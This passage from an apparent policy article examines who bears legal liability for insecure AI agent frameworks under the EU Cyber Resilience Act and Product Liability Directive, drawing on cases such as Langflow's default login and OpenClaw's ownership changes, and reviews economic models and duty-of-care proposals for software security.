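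The directive is wider than the Cyber Resilience Act in that it also covers software that runs on the company's own servers. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, lists software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers.

It covers a much narrower range of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. Someone whose agent deleted family photographs might have a case, but the company with the $200,000 cloud bill would not. Business losses are probably the largest that insecure frameworks cause.

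The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* notes that open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt from product liability. A manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's flaws. A company's free edition is probably exempt too if courts follow the Commission's approach to the Cyber Resilience Act, but they may not, because that act is a separate law.

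Another possible way to avoid liability is the European Union's exclusion of "the mere source code of software" from the directive's definition of a product. The exclusion is easy to apply to a program that someone must translate into machine code before running it. But many agent frameworks are written in Python, and people normally run Python programs straight from the source code. A court may have to decide whether a downloaded framework is a product or just information.

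Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and must use older national rules. The amount a founder risks may therefore differ between member states for a while.

### One framework under four owners

The same code can carry heavy legal duties or none, depending on who publishes it. The table shows these duties once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full.

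| Owner | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | Who compensates an injured consumer |
|---|---|---|
| An individual with a free hobby project | None | Usually nobody |
| A venture-backed company with two editions | Manufacturer for the paid edition, steward for the free one | The company for the paid edition; probably nobody for the free one |
| The same company after a buyer acquires its shares | The same as before | The same company, now with a richer parent |
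| A foundation with corporate donors | Steward | Nobody, unless a company has built the code into its own product |

OpenClaw was a hobby project until its founder joined OpenAI. Making one unpaid programmer liable for thousands of strangers' losses would be unfair and would probably drive many such programmers away. Open-source organisations made this objection while the EU was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, and Lasota credits them with broad changes to the text. Under the Act, an individual may now take donations, and may even charge for support if the money only covers costs, including reasonable living expenses. But the draft guidance treats giving security updates only to donors as charging a price.

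The exemption that protects volunteers also protects a venture-backed company's free edition. MinIO fixed a critical flaw only in its paid product, and it would still face no fine for leaving the free edition unrepaired. The law may help free users indirectly, since a company that has to build a secure default for its paid edition can choose to copy it to the free one at little cost.

None of Langflow's three owners would clearly have risked a fine under the act for its automatic login. Its founders offered it for free, so they would probably have been stewards at most, even if the act had been in force in 2023. DataStax also sold a hosted version, which would usually fall outside the act. IBM would be a manufacturer for any paid product that contains Langflow, but not for the free edition that most people download.

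Acquirers often buy a company's shares. The company then continues to exist and keeps its duties and debts, which the new owner will have to deal with.

An acquirer can instead buy only the code and the name. It then becomes the manufacturer of the versions it sells under that name. If it substantially modifies an older version and supplies it commercially, it also takes on the duties for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects the whole product's security. Earlier versions remain the old company's responsibility. If that company has closed, nobody may be left to repair them, because the act requires a closing company only to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users.

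American courts similarly hold that a buyer of assets generally doesn't inherit the seller's liabilities unless it agreed to take them on, the deal was really a merger, the new business merely continues the old one, or the parties meant to cheat creditors. Founders who wanted to escape claims could therefore sell the code, pay out the proceeds and close the company. The exceptions cover the crudest versions of this, but a victim would have to find the new owner and prove that an exception applies. Hiring the team and letting the company fail, as some AI companies do, is even harder to challenge.

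The founders normally owe nothing in any of these cases, since shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts. Once they sell, liability affects them only through a lower price, money the buyer holds back, or a warranty they broke. A law could make whoever buys a product's name and code responsible for the versions already in use. That would remove the easiest way to avoid liability, but it would also discourage buyers from taking over a failing company's software, which might leave its users worse off.

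A foundation can take corporate donations without becoming a manufacturer, provided it spends all its earnings after costs on its nonprofit aims. The European Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines, and donors don't become liable by donating. But a company that builds the foundation's code into a product it sells has to check that code and share its repairs with the maintainers. From December 2027, these duties would apply to Microsoft's product based on OpenClaw, if Microsoft sells it in the EU. Such duties may bring OpenClaw more security work than the foundation's duties as a steward will.

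### Should the vendor or the user pay?

The vendor writes the code, but users also affect how much damage a flaw does, so making the vendor pay for every loss may not be best. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models a vendor that sets a price and users who decide whether to buy the software and whether to install its patches. Users who don't patch endanger everyone else, because attacks spread from one machine to another.

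One study compared three policies: making the vendor pay for users' losses, making it pay part of the cost of patching, and setting a minimum security standard. When the quality of the software was fixed, compensating users for losses did badly because users who expect compensation have less reason to patch. Sharing the cost of patching worked better in some conditions. When the vendor could also invest in better code, a minimum standard was sometimes better than either kind of liability.

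This somewhat supports the EU's decision to rely mainly on security requirements. But in the model, the vendor can raise its price to cover its costs, which a company can't do with a free framework. A company that faced large claims over its free edition might withdraw it from Europe or stop publishing it.

A sensible rule would place liability on whoever could have prevented the loss more cheaply. Langflow's owner should bear the losses from attacks before March 2025, because until then even operators who had turned on the login were exposed. Once the fix was out and attackers were known to be using the flaw, an operator who ignored the fix for a year had a much weaker claim. The same reasoning favours making vendors responsible for defaults, because one change by the vendor saves thousands of users having to find the same setting.

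Liability of any kind works poorly against a company that can't pay. A start-up with $3m in the bank can't lose more than that, so a $50m claim deters it no more than a $3m one. This is why, in the invented example, liability justified the security work only if somebody could pay the early claims. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer that has to pay for breaches will want to inspect the framework's default settings. But insurers have little experience of losses from agents, and might charge small companies so much that only large ones could afford to publish a framework. A security standard avoids part of the problem because an authority can enforce it before anyone is harmed.

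### A duty of care for software

Several American lawyers have tried to define how careful the law should require software companies to be. Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* (2024) proposes a standard with three layers. A company would be liable if its product had any of a list of well-known dangerous features, such as a built-in password. Courts would judge other flaws much as they judge defects in ordinary products. A company that followed good development practices would be protected from liability for any remaining flaws.

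The list would have covered Langflow's built-in administrator account. It would also be easy to enforce, because anyone can check for the listed features and founders know in advance what to remove. But it would go out of date. A list written in 2022 would probably not have mentioned prompt injection.

Legally protecting companies that follow good practices is riskier. Some American states already do this. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. This rewards companies that prepare, but also those with good paperwork. LiteLLM had certificates before both attacks on it in 2026. A defence that depended on tests of the released software would be harder to obtain without doing the security work.

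These proposals leave open how to treat a rich company's free product. One option would be to treat free software as commercial once its publisher has sold shares to outside investors, who expect to profit from it eventually. Volunteers and foundations would remain exempt, but founders would have to meet basic standards while they are building up users for an exit. Very young companies would have to pay to meet these standards, and many of them will fail before anyone depends on their code. Applying the rule only above a certain number of users would spare most of them.

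### Have companies started to spend more?

There is little evidence yet that the new laws have changed what anyone spends on security. The reporting rules are less than three months old, and the main requirements are a year away. In early 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed small and medium-sized companies about their readiness. It told the Commission's expert group that size was the most consistent influence on how prepared a company was, and that companies were weakest at responding to incidents and looking after products over their lifetime. The smallest framework companies therefore probably have the most to do, though the survey did not measure spending.

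Some organisations have begun to prepare. The Linux Foundation has set up its reporting service, which takes staff time even if it repairs nothing. A group of open-source organisations hopes that the act will also bring in money. The EU may create a voluntary scheme in which projects document their security for the manufacturers that use them, and *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) presents this as a possible source of long-term funding. The Commission also plans a fund for open-source maintenance in its next long-term budget. Unlike current funds, the scheme and the planned fund would not depend on donors' goodwill, but neither is paying for repairs yet.

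Older laws offer a rough guide to what reporting duties can achieve. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that American states' disclosure laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. This modest effect could have come from customers protecting themselves after a warning as well as from companies spending more.

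Langflow began requiring a login by default six weeks after the EU's reporting rules took effect. IBM may have been preparing for December 2027, when the products it sells will need secure defaults. But the year's attacks on Langflow were reason enough to make the change.
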